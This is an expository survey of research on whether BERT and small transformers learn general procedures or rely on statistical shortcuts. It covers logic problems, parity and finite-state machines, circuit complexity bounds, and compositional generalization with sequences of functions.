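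Forward chaining, a simple procedure, solves all of these problems. It starts with the stated facts, finds every rule whose conditions are all proved, adds their conclusions to the proved statements, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT model with n layers can carry out n − 2 steps of this procedure. Their proof specifies the values that a model would normally learn in training. The first layer parses the text, and later layers each perform one step. The standard BERT has 12 layers, enough for ten steps, and a version with these hand-set values solved every problem.

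They then trained ordinary BERT models on problems sampled in two ways. In the "rules first" method, a program picks the number of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and computes the answer. In the "labels first" method, the program first chooses which adjectives are true, then writes facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem. Each training set had equal numbers of problems at every depth (the number of reasoning steps required). The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

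| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

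Forward chaining works equally well however the problems are sampled, so a model that had learned it would not show these drops. Training on both kinds of problem removed the failure on those kinds, but a small change to the second sampling method brought it back. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The model trained on rules-first problems still solved 99.3% of the two-step problems sampled by the other method, so it may have learned something that works for short proofs, though it clearly hadn't learned the general procedure.

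### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the high scores to statistical features, which are simple measurements of a problem that correlate with its answer, such as the number of rules. Among the rules-first problems, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

This correlation comes from logic itself. Adding a rule can let a reasoner prove more, but it can never undo an existing proof. Suppose a program fixes the facts and the question, and then adds random rules one at a time. Let S(r) be the set of statements that can be proved from the first r rules. Everything in S(r) is also in S(r + 1), so for any question q,

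$$\Pr[\,q \in S(r)\,] \le \Pr[\,q \in S(r+1)\,]$$

More rules therefore tend to mean more "true" answers, unless someone has deliberately arranged the sample to prevent it. The same argument applies to the number of facts. Longer rules tend to mean fewer "true" answers, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

To check whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the rules-first collection in which "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. A model trained on the original collection scored 95.5% on its six-step problems but 88.3% on those in the balanced version, so it had been using this feature. Training on the balanced version raised accuracy on six-step labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The model still got nearly a third of them wrong, and other features remained in the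 data.

Removing several features at once soon requires generating far more problems. If a share p of the problems with some combination of features have the answer "true", only 1 − p have the answer "false", but a balanced collection needs half of each. The program must therefore generate at least 0.5/(1 − p) times as many problems as the collection will contain. Among problems with 15 facts, the answer was "true" for 90.8%, so the factor is about 5.5. Restricting these to a certain average rule length raised the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raised them to 99.1% and about 56. Each figure covers only one combination of values, and nobody has thought to measure many other features.

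Newer models do far better on logic problems in general. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), GPT-5 got between 99.5% and 100% right at every proof depth from zero to nine, without any examples in the prompt. BERT also scored high on a single collection, but it had trained on hundreds of thousands of problems from the same generator. GPT-5 had no examples from which to learn the collection's statistics, so those statistics are a less likely explanation for its score.

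### Why training settles on the easier feature

Retraining showed that ESIM and BERT, unlike decomposable attention, were able to process the passive sentences correctly. BERT can also represent a complete solution to SimpleLogic, so architectural limits don't explain these two models' errors. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the answers well.

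Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made this idea precise by measuring a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as that feature allows. If all positive examples have values above zero and all negative examples have values below it, one piece is enough. If the examples alternate between positive and negative across five bands of values, the boundary needs four pieces.

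The researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which determined the answer on its own. The networks used only the simple feature. Replacing it with random values reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

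The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues joined handwritten 0s to photos of cars and handwritten 1s to photos of trucks. Four standard image networks learned to separate the two classes perfectly using only the digits, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photos alone. In another experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, so networks can rely on a simple cue even when it lowers their score on an ordinary test.

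Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice as a matter of cost. Think of a trained model as a compressed record of the answers in its training data. The total length of the record is L + ND, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. A rule that is more complex than a cue but predicts better gives a shorter record only when

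$$N > \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{cue}}}{D_{\text{cue}} - D_{\text{rule}}}$$

MNLI illustrates how this could favor a heuristic. If each of the 261 examples that contradict lexical overlap takes ten extra bits to correct, the corrections total 2,610 bits, and replacing the heuristic with grammar is worthwhile only if the grammar adds fewer bits than that to the model's description. Adding thousands of HANS-like examples greatly increases the number of bits needed to keep the heuristic. Pretraining could also help by reducing the number of bits needed to add grammar. This would fit BERT's somewhat better scores on HANS, though McCoy and colleagues could not separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

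Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with colors and small watermarks as cues. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts. More data did not always help, since the theory predicts that with enough of it, networks will use complicated cues, such as the watermarks, that improve predictions on the training sources but fail elsewhere. The theory treats a network as an ideal compressor, which is at best an approximation.

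There is also no agreed way to measure simplicity outside such experiments. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work used partly artificial data because it had no general definition of a feature. Nobody can count the straight pieces needed for "the doctor paid the actor", so calling lexical overlap simpler than grammar is still only a plausible judgment. The claim that networks ignore the harder feature completely may also be too strong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the joined digits and photos and found networks that did use the photos.

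How strongly a model favors a cue also depends on the data and the training method. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes a linear model with one reliable feature of strength β<sub>c</sub> and one cue of strength β<sub>s</sub> that agrees with the answer in a fraction α of examples. The model favors the cue when β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>. To be favored, a cue that is right 90% of the time must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the reliable feature, and a cue that is right 60% of the time must be more than five times as strong.

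*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training algorithms on handwritten digits with an extra pixel that reveals the answer in training but not in the test. Standard gradient descent learns the dominant feature first, while Muon, a newer method, learns both at a similar rate. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied mainly on the digit and did better on the test than Muon. Muon did better when the pixel was bright and gradient descent relied mainly on it.

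## Transformers of fixed depth on tasks that need many steps in sequence

The logic problems in SimpleLogic took at most six steps of reasoning, and the standard BERT has enough layers for ten. Many tasks have no maximum number of steps. The obvious way to check whether a string of 1,000 bits contains an odd number of 1s is to go through it bit by bit, which takes 1,000 steps, but a 12-layer transformer has only 12 layers however long the string is. Yet transformers can score close to 100% on such tasks with strings many times longer than their number of layers.

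### Layers and sequential steps

A transformer has a vector for each position in its input. A position usually holds a word or a piece of one, but in most of the experiments below it holds a single bit or symbol. Each layer updates all the vectors in two stages. The first is attention, the only stage in which information moves between positions. For position i, it computes a weighted average over positions j:

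$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here q, k and v are vectors that the layer computes from its input at each position, and d is the length of q and k. The better q<sub>i</sub> matches k<sub>j</sub>, the more weight position j gets. In models that generate text, j covers only position i and earlier positions. In the second stage, a small feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The results go to the next layer, and the model computes its answer from the last layer's output.

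A transformer layer processes all positions in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so the number of sequential steps in a single pass depends on the number of layers and not on the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) accordingly treats the number of layers as a constant while the input can have any length. A recurrent network such as an LSTM takes one step per position, so its number of steps grows with the input. A chain of thought also adds sequential steps, since the language model takes another pass for every token it writes.

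### Finite-state machines and parity

The simplest model of a computation with many sequential steps is a finite-state machine. It has a finite number of states and reads one symbol at a time. A fixed rule δ gives the state after symbol t from the previous state and the symbol:

$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t)$$

The parity machine has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so the string 1011 takes the machine through "odd", "odd", "even" and "odd". Another machine tracks the order of five cups as somebody rearranges them. It has 120 states, one for each order, and each input symbol is a rearrangement.

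Applying the parity rule one symbol at a time takes as many steps as there are symbols. But parity depends only on the number of 1s, which a transformer can count in a single layer, as Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. If all the attention weights are equal, attention returns the average of the bits, which is 17/40 for a string of 40 bits with seventeen 1s. The feedforward network then converts the average to a parity, giving "odd" for 17/40, "even" for 18/40, and so on. A table with 41 entries, one for each possible count, is enough, and Liu and colleagues show how to build such a table from four artificial neurons per entry.

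A table of all 256 eight-bit strings is small enough to memorize, but a table of all 64-bit strings would need 2<sup>64</sup> entries, or about 18 quintillion. A table of the possible counts of ones in a 64-bit string needs only 65. A model with a high score on random 64-bit strings therefore can't have memorized the strings, but it may have memorized which of the 65 counts are odd.

The table of counts still has to grow with the string, and the averages for neighboring counts get closer together, differing by 1/40 for 40 bits and by 1/40,000 for 40,000 bits. Whether a transformer can represent parity at every length therefore depends on the size and precision theorists allow it. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer that stores each number with a fixed number of bits cannot keep spreading its attention evenly as strings get longer. Such a transformer can compute only functions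 in AC<sup>0</sup>, the class computable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

Researchers have known since the 1980s that parity is not in AC<sup>0</sup>, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof. For n bits, the number of gates that a circuit of depth d needs grows exponentially with n<sup>1/(d−1)</sup>. Theorists therefore often let numerical precision grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to distinguish the possible counts of 1s.

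### Shallow solutions for other machines

Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it computes all of a machine's states correctly and its depth grows more slowly than the input length. Geirhos and colleagues use the word differently, for a solution that fails when conditions change. The parity construction is correct for every string up to the length it was built for.

Their first theorem is that every finite-state machine has a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. It computes what each symbol does to every possible state, without first finding the machine's current state. In the parity machine, 1 means "switch" and 0 means "stay". Two neighboring instructions can be combined into one. For example, "switch" followed by "switch" is equivalent to "stay". The first layer combines each instruction with the one before it, the second combines the results into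 blocks of four, and the third into blocks of eight. Seven layers are enough for 100 symbols, and 20 are enough for a million. The required width depends on the number of states but not on the input length.

For many machines, even a constant number of layers is enough. Liu and colleagues prove this with a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which splits any finite-state machine into elementary parts, much as a number splits into primes. In machines called solvable, these parts are counters that wrap around, like the parity machine, and memory cells that hold a value until something resets them. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part, and the number of parts that must run in sequence depends only on the number of states. However, the networks in the proof can be very wide, with a bound on width that grows exponentially or faster with the number of states.

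Some solvable machines have much smaller solutions. For example, two layers are enough for a machine that moves left or right along a row of squares, and stays put when a move would take it past either end, however long the row is. The first layer adds up the moves, and the second finds the most recent time the machine was at an end, because nothing before that affects where it is now.

The machine that tracks four cups is solvable, but the one that tracks five is not. Liu and colleagues prove that, for machines that are not solvable, a transformer with a constant number of layers fails once the input is long enough, unless the function classes TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are the same. The theorem applies to transformers whose width grows no faster than some power of the input length and whose precision grows with the logarithm of that length.

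### TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>

Like AC<sup>0</sup>, both classes consist of the functions that a certain type of circuit can compute, with a separate circuit for each input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. They differ in the gates and the depth:

- TC<sup>0</sup> circuits have a fixed depth. Their gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1.
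- NC<sup>1</sup> circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates with a limited number of inputs each, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

Every function in TC<sup>0</sup> is also in NC<sup>1</sup>, because a small circuit of logarithmic depth can do the work of a majority gate.

Kolaitis and Sengupta explain why single-pass transformers fall within TC<sup>0</sup>. The hardest part of a layer for a circuit to imitate is the averaging, and a circuit with majority gates can average many numbers at a fixed depth. A fixed number of layers therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in NC<sup>1</sup>, because David Barrington proved in 1986 that any function in NC<sup>1</sup> can be rewritten as a problem of this kind. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track the cups at every length, every function in NC<sup>1</sup>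 would also be in TC<sup>0</sup>, and the two classes would be equal.

Theorists generally expect the classes to differ, but this was still a conjecture in October 2026, when Altabaa and colleagues used it as an assumption. *TC0 wires*, an entry on an online list of open problems last checked in August 2026, describes how near a proof may be. Researchers have shown that a TC<sup>0</sup> circuit of depth d needs at least about

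$$n^{1+c^{-d}},\qquad c\approx 2.41$$

wires to compute the parity of n bits. A bound of the same form for every c greater than 1, proved for one of the hardest functions in NC<sup>1</sup> instead of parity, would be enough to separate the classes. Liu and colleagues' theorem does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved that hypothesis, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported. OpenAI's disproof came with a computer-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so limits derived from the hypothesis have lost their support.

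Even if the classes do differ, the theorem implies little about any particular benchmark, because it doesn't specify the input length at which a transformer with, say, 16 layers has to start failing.

### What the trained transformers learned

Training may not find a shallow solution even when one exists, so Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on 19 finite-state machines. The input was a random sequence of 100 symbols, and the model had to output the machine's state after every symbol. Each model trained on at most a few million of the more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences, so it could not have memorized the test.

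The table shows the share of states that the best of 20 runs got right on new sequences of the same kind.

| Machine | Solvable | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets of two types, nested up to 4 deep | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | yes | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Order of four objects | yes | 17.6% | 27.1% | 72.5% | 99.9% |
| Order of five objects | no | 11.8% | 19.7% | 51.8% | 99.9% |
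| Order of five objects, moving three at a time | no | 23.1% | 46.7% | 100% | 100% |

With enough layers, the best run passed 99% on every machine, including the unsolvable ones. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because seven layers are in principle enough for any machine on 100 symbols. The scores also don't separate solvable machines from unsolvable ones. With eight layers, the models did worse on the solvable machine that tracks the order of four objects than on the last machine in the table, which is unsolvable. Liu and colleagues note that machines with more states also have more informative labels, which may make them easier to learn.

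The scores look better than they otherwise might for two reasons. First, they come from the best runs. Training was unstable, and the typical run was often much worse. On parity with two layers, the median was 83%. Second, the scores count each state separately, so a model that gets 99% of states right still makes an average of one error per sequence. A parity model that handled the first 66 bits perfectly and guessed the rest would score 83%.

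Liu and colleagues looked inside models trained on the task of moving along a row of squares for signs of the two-layer solution. Some parts of the first layer spread their attention evenly over the earlier moves, as a network that adds them up would, and some parts of the last layer attended strongly to the times when the machine was at one end of the row. The researchers do not claim that the models as a whole worked like the constructions in their proofs.

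### Different shares of 1s and greater lengths

If a transformer computes parity by looking up the number of 1s in a table, it should fail on counts that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues checked this with models trained on strings of 40 random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely. They tested the models on strings of the same length, with the probability of a 1 ranging from 5% to 95%. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the probability moved away from 50%, while an LSTM trained on the same task stayed at 100%.

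The failures were worse for low counts than for high ones. Because the models were learning the parity after every bit, they had seen low counts many times, but mostly near the start of a string. A count of four typically comes up around the eighth bit, while only about one in 12 million random 40-bit strings has exactly four 1s in total. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate counts with positions. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training improved accuracy on low counts considerably.

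The transformers also did worse than the LSTM at length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. After training on 40 symbols, the transformers became much less accurate on longer sequences for both parity and nested brackets, while the LSTM remained perfect up to 128 symbols, the longest length tested. Shifting the position numbers again reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Transformers could match the LSTM if they wrote out each state and had a built-in preference for attending to recent positions.

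The LSTM has an advantage because it only has to learn what each symbol does when the count so far is even and when it is odd, and both cases come up constantly in any random string. The transformer's solution uses the count itself, and training covers only some counts. A complete table of counts would correctly solve the task for any string of that length, but a table with gaps is also a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. An in-distribution test hardly reveals the gaps, because the counts missing from training are almost always missing from the test too.

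### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Liu and colleagues' theorems belong to one of several competing accounts of what transformers can do. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven, each of which replaces the transformer with something simpler to analyze. Some assume that attention picks out a single position, which rules out counting. Another, C-RASP, treats attention as plain averaging, which allows counting but makes it hard to look up a particular item. A third type is based only on how much information has to move between parts of the input. Sensitivity, the only one of the seven that concerns training, predicts that transformers will have trouble learning functions like parity, whose output changes if almost any single input bit changes.

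The researchers worked out which of 19 tasks each theory predicts are easy and which are hard, proving new results where the literature had none. They then trained small transformers on the tasks. The in-distribution test used a four-layer model and inputs of 8 to 256 items. They counted a task as easy if at least one of five runs, with any of the training set sizes they tried, scored 90% or more on the largest inputs, on a scale where guessing scores 0%.

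| Theory | "Easy" predictions that were right | "Hard" predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 6 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| AC<sup>0</sup> | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| TC<sup>0</sup> | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
| C-RASP | 6 of 7 | 10 of 12 |
| MPC | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
| BAPO | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| Sensitivity | 5 of 8 | 1 of 1 |
| All | 47 of 83 | 34 of 40 |

In total, 85% of the "hard" predictions were right, compared with 57% of the "easy" ones. Altabaa and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Many "easy" predictions are based on a solution a researcher constructed by hand, which training may never find. Others mean only that a theory doesn't rule the task out. TC<sup>0</sup>, for example, contains everything a single-pass transformer can compute, but may also contain functions that transformers can't. The totals count some tasks several times, since the theories often give the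 same prediction. A right prediction can also have the wrong explanation, as several of the parity predictions seem to.

The verdict on nested brackets depends heavily on the test. The model received a correctly nested string and had to list, after every bracket, all the symbols that could come next. Its answer for a string counted as correct only if every list was right. When the nesting was at most four deep, the task is easy according to all six theories that make a prediction, and the four-layer model solved it at every size up to 256 pairs of brackets.

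To test length generalization, Altabaa and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 32 pairs of brackets and tested them on up to 256. They tried 27 configurations, combining three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position, and ran each five times. None solved the limited-nesting task on strings of up to 256 pairs, with either one or two types of bracket. Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern of success at the training length and failure beyond it, although they scored each position separately.

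With unlimited nesting and one type of bracket, the results were nearly the reverse. The four-layer model solved this task only up to 64 pairs when it was trained and tested on the same length. But in the length test, one run of one configuration trained on strings of up to 32 pairs and succeeded at 256. This task has an especially simple solution, because comparing the number of opening and closing brackets is enough to determine whether any bracket is still open. The successful configuration had no position encoding beyond a marker at the start of the string. The same-length test used a single, different encoding, so part of the contrast may come from the architecture.

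Altabaa and colleagues also gave 17 of the tasks to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off. None of the models solved parity or any of the bracket tasks at 128 items, though GPT-5 solved parity at that size when allowed to reason. The language models also could not tell whether at least half the bits in a 128-bit string were 1s, which the small transformers had learned to do for 256 bits. A model with enough layers for a task, and far more training overall than the small transformers, may still not have learned to do it in a single pass.

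### Why parity failed in one study and succeeded in another

Altabaa and colleagues could not train transformers to compute parity on strings of just eight bits, but Liu and colleagues succeeded with strings of 100. Altabaa and colleagues trained their model to give a single answer after the last bit. Liu and colleagues trained theirs to give the parity so far after every bit, so each string of 100 bits came with 100 labels.

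Whether a model learning parity gets a label after every bit or only at the end probably matters a great deal. Someone who knows seven of eight random bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity of all eight. With only a final label, a model that has learned to use some of the bits therefore does no better than one that has learned nothing, and its error gives little indication of how to improve it. With a label after every bit, the first label is the first bit, the second depends on two bits, and so on, so the model can reduce its error by learning the short cases first. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, some of what it learns from the short cases may carry over to the longer ones.

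Neither study tested this explanation for parity, and they differed in many other ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output | parity after every bit | parity of the whole string |
| Layers | 1 to 16 | 4 |
| Vector length at each position | 512 | 256 |
| Training strings | at least 600,000, all new | up to 65,536, repeated |
| Updates to the learned values | at least 37,500 | 2,048 |
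| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.00003 to 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Runs per setting | 20 | 5 |

Bad luck in the five runs is an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues' median run with four layers got 81% of the states right over 100 bits, which would be hard to do without reliably getting the first eight right. But the longer training, the smaller updates or the size of the model could well have made a difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that an earlier team failed to train transformers on parity because its models were too small.

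The best evidence that the labels matter comes from another of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks, finding a link in a graph. Their small transformers learned it only when every link had a label, but the researchers had also moved the question to before the graph, so the labels were not the only change.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues hid a random share of the labels during training. Transformers still learned parity, although they did much worse at tracking the order of five objects. This result doesn't rule out that the models learned the short cases first, because hiding labels at random leaves some of them on the first few bits. A clearer test would be to train Altabaa and colleagues' model with a label after every bit and change nothing else.

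## Transformers on new combinations of known functions

Transformers that had learned parity on random strings failed on longer strings and on strings with unusual counts of 1s. Tests of systematicity, which use new combinations of familiar parts, can reveal similar gaps. A high score on these tests seems to show that a model has learned the parts and how to combine them.

In experiments published in 2026, transformers scored nearly 100% on one test of new combinations of known functions and exactly 0% on another that differed only by a function that does nothing. The high scores came from new combinations that gave the same results as combinations in the training data.

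### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, an early test of this kind, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. SCAN has 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice" and "walk left and run", which a model must translate into lists of actions. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, including LSTMs. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. When the test commands required more actions than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

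In another version of the test, the training data included "jump" only as a command by itself, alongside all kinds of combinations with "walk", "run" and "look". No network scored above 1.2% on commands like "jump twice". When "turn left" was the isolated command instead, the best score was 90.3%. Turning left is also part of the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it many times in context, which they hadn't with jumping. Adding 32 different combined commands with "jump" to the training data raised the score to 88.4%.

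### Adding a function that does nothing

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, gave small transformers a list of functions and a string of letters. The model had to output the result of applying the functions in order. One set of functions consisted of six operations on strings:

- *sort* puts the letters in alphabetical order
- *filter* keeps only the vowels
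- *mode* returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie
- *shift* replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet
- *concatenate* joins two strings
- *union* joins two strings and drops repeated letters

The other set consisted of six random lookup tables, each of which replaces every letter with a different one.

Six functions, each used once, can be ordered in 720 ways. The researchers trained the models on 576 of these sequences (80%) and tested them on the other 144. An answer counted as correct only if every letter was right, so guessing would score close to 0%.

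Some of the models, called direct models, learned only from the final output of each sequence. With the lookup tables, they scored exactly 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six functions. When the researchers padded every sequence to seven functions with a function that leaves its input unchanged, the scores rose to nearly 100%. Direct models also did well with the string operations, especially on sequences of four to six functions. In the settings where they succeeded, they generally scored between 70% and 100%.

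The models had learned something despite scoring 0%, since they got at least 90% right when they applied training sequences to new strings. A shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the 0%, because the three-layer models failed even with two lookup tables, and 12-layer models showed the same pattern.

### When a new sequence computes an old function

Pruthi and colleagues explain the difference by what they call composition equivalence. Two sequences of functions, F and F′, are equivalent over a set of inputs S if

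$$F(x)=F'(x)\quad\text{for every } x \in S$$

A function that returns its input unchanged can go anywhere in a sequence without affecting the result. Six lookup tables and one such function can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but these produce only 720 different overall functions, with seven orders for each. If 80% of the orders are randomly chosen for training, the chance that a given test sequence has no equivalent in the training set is about 0.2<sup>6</sup>, or one in 15,600. A model could therefore get nearly every sequence right by learning these 720 functions and which sequences belong to each. Without the unchanging function, different orders of the lookup tables almost always give different results. The researchers compared the sequences on 1,000 random strings and found no two that were equivalent.

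The string operations produce equivalences that hold for some inputs only:

| Input | *filter*, then *mode*, then *sort* | *mode*, then *sort*, then *filter* |
|---|---|---|
| banana | aaa → a → a | a → a → a |
| cccabe | ae → a → a | c → c → (nothing) |

The two sequences agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. A model trained on the first sequence could therefore apply that sequence in place of the second and still answer correctly for "banana", but it would answer incorrectly for "cccabe".

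To measure the effect, Pruthi and colleagues ran all 720 orderings of the string operations on 1,000 random strings and compared the outputs. They linked two orderings if their outputs matched on more than 1% of the strings, then grouped orderings connected by a chain of links. This produced 14 groups. They then varied the share of test orderings that had at least one member of their group in the training data.

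| Test sequences with a group member in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct models | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

Fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained language model from Google, showed a similar rise.

The models sometimes failed on a test sequence even when training included an equivalent one. At 50% sharing, half the test sequences had an equivalent in training, so getting all of those right would have given a score of 50%, but the models scored 10%. Pruthi and colleagues point out that some groups are small and some of the equivalences hold for only part of the inputs. In a similar experiment with lookup tables, models needed four or five equivalent sequences in training before they could handle the others in the group.

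### How much overlap counts

The 1% threshold is very strict, so the researchers repeated the experiment with higher ones. At 95%, for example, they linked two sequences only if their outputs matched on more than 95% of the strings.

| Threshold for a link | Accuracy with no groups shared | Accuracy with all groups shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
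| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The scores in the top row differ somewhat from the 0.4% and 78.2% that the paper reports elsewhere for the same threshold, but the rise is large in both cases.

The middle column shows how easily a benchmark designer could be misled. If the designer removed only near-duplicates from the test, using the 95% threshold, direct models would get 84% of the "new" sequences right, but many of those sequences still give the same output as a training sequence on most strings. Each training string contained six different letters, so *mode* returns the alphabetically first letter. By that rule, the two sequences in the "banana" example agree on about 58% of random strings, which would link them at a threshold of 25% but not at 75%.

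The thresholds also provide a rough check of the explanation. When no groups are shared, the share of strings on which a test sequence matches any one training sequence is at most the threshold, so a model that treated each new sequence as one particular old one could score no higher than that. The scores are below the threshold in every row except the first, where 4% is slightly above the 1% threshold. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the models worked this way.

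### Models that write out each step

Pruthi and colleagues also trained transformers to write the output of each function before applying the next. These step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences of the training length, including sequences of lookup tables with no equivalents. They only have to apply one function at a time, and the training data contains many examples of each function.

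The step-by-step models did much worse when the number of functions differed from training. Padding kept the sequences the same length, but it changed how often each function appeared in each position. The researchers call the match between training and test in this respect module coverage. They measured the mismatch with

$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{f}P^{\text{test}}_j(f)\,\ln\frac{P^{\text{test}}_j(f)}{P^{\text{train}}_j(f)}$$

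where k is the length of the sequence and P<sub>j</sub>(f) is the share of sequences with function f in position j. The measure is zero if these shares are the same in training and test. Suppose two functions each fill a position half the time in the test, but 90% and 10% of the time in training. That position contributes 0.51 to the sum. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. A similar measure for pairs of neighboring functions also predicted lower accuracy, although with lookup tables the drop came mainly when some pairs were missing from training altogether.

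With the string operations, the step-by-step models sometimes gave the right final answer after a wrong intermediate one, which is possible because some operations discard information. For example, a mistake in sorting a string does not change its most frequent letter. Lookup tables discard nothing, and with them the models got the final answer right exactly as often as they got every step right. A score based only on final answers can therefore overstate how well a model carries out the steps.

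### Equivalent programs in LiveCodeBench

Programmers often solve the same problem in different ways, so benchmarks of real code contain equivalent programs too. One task in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, is to predict a program's output from its code and input. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, on this task. They chose nine problems with six solutions each and added four of the six solutions to the training data for none, five or all nine problems.

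Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially as the training data covered more of the nine problems, but only slightly when the data covered none of them. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference, so the model was not simply matching names to answers. On a few problems, the model improved even when the training data included no other solution to them, perhaps because the data contained similar programs under other names.

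This evidence is weaker than the results on strings. The solutions differed in length, structure and software libraries in ways the researchers could not control. They do not claim that equivalence is the only reason for the improvement. They also had to assume that the task was not in Llama's original training, which they checked by measuring Llama's accuracy on it before fine-tuning.

### What a learner with fixed features can combine

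Equivalence explains how a model can succeed without combining anything new. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) analyzes how kernel models, a simple type of learner, handle combinations that are new. A kernel model turns its input into a fixed list of features and learns only how much weight to give each one. Very wide neural networks, and networks that start training with large weights, behave approximately like kernel models because their features barely change during training.

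A kernel model's output for an input x can also be written in terms of the training examples x<sub>i</sub>:

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

Here K measures how similar two inputs are, and training determines the numbers a<sub>i</sub>. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that this similarity depends only on how many parts the inputs share. For inputs with two parts, the similarity is κ<sub>0</sub>, κ<sub>1</sub> or κ<sub>2</sub> when they share zero, one or two parts.

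Suppose the model receives a new pair (u, v). A training example may have u in first place or v in second place, but it can't have both, because then the pair would not be new. The output is therefore

$$f(u,v)=\kappa_0\sum_i a_i+(\kappa_1-\kappa_0)\Big(\sum_{i \text{ with } u} a_i+\sum_{i \text{ with } v} a_i\Big)$$

This is a constant plus one number that depends only on u and another that depends only on v. With three or more parts, the model can also add a number for each smaller combination that appeared in training, such as the first two parts together.

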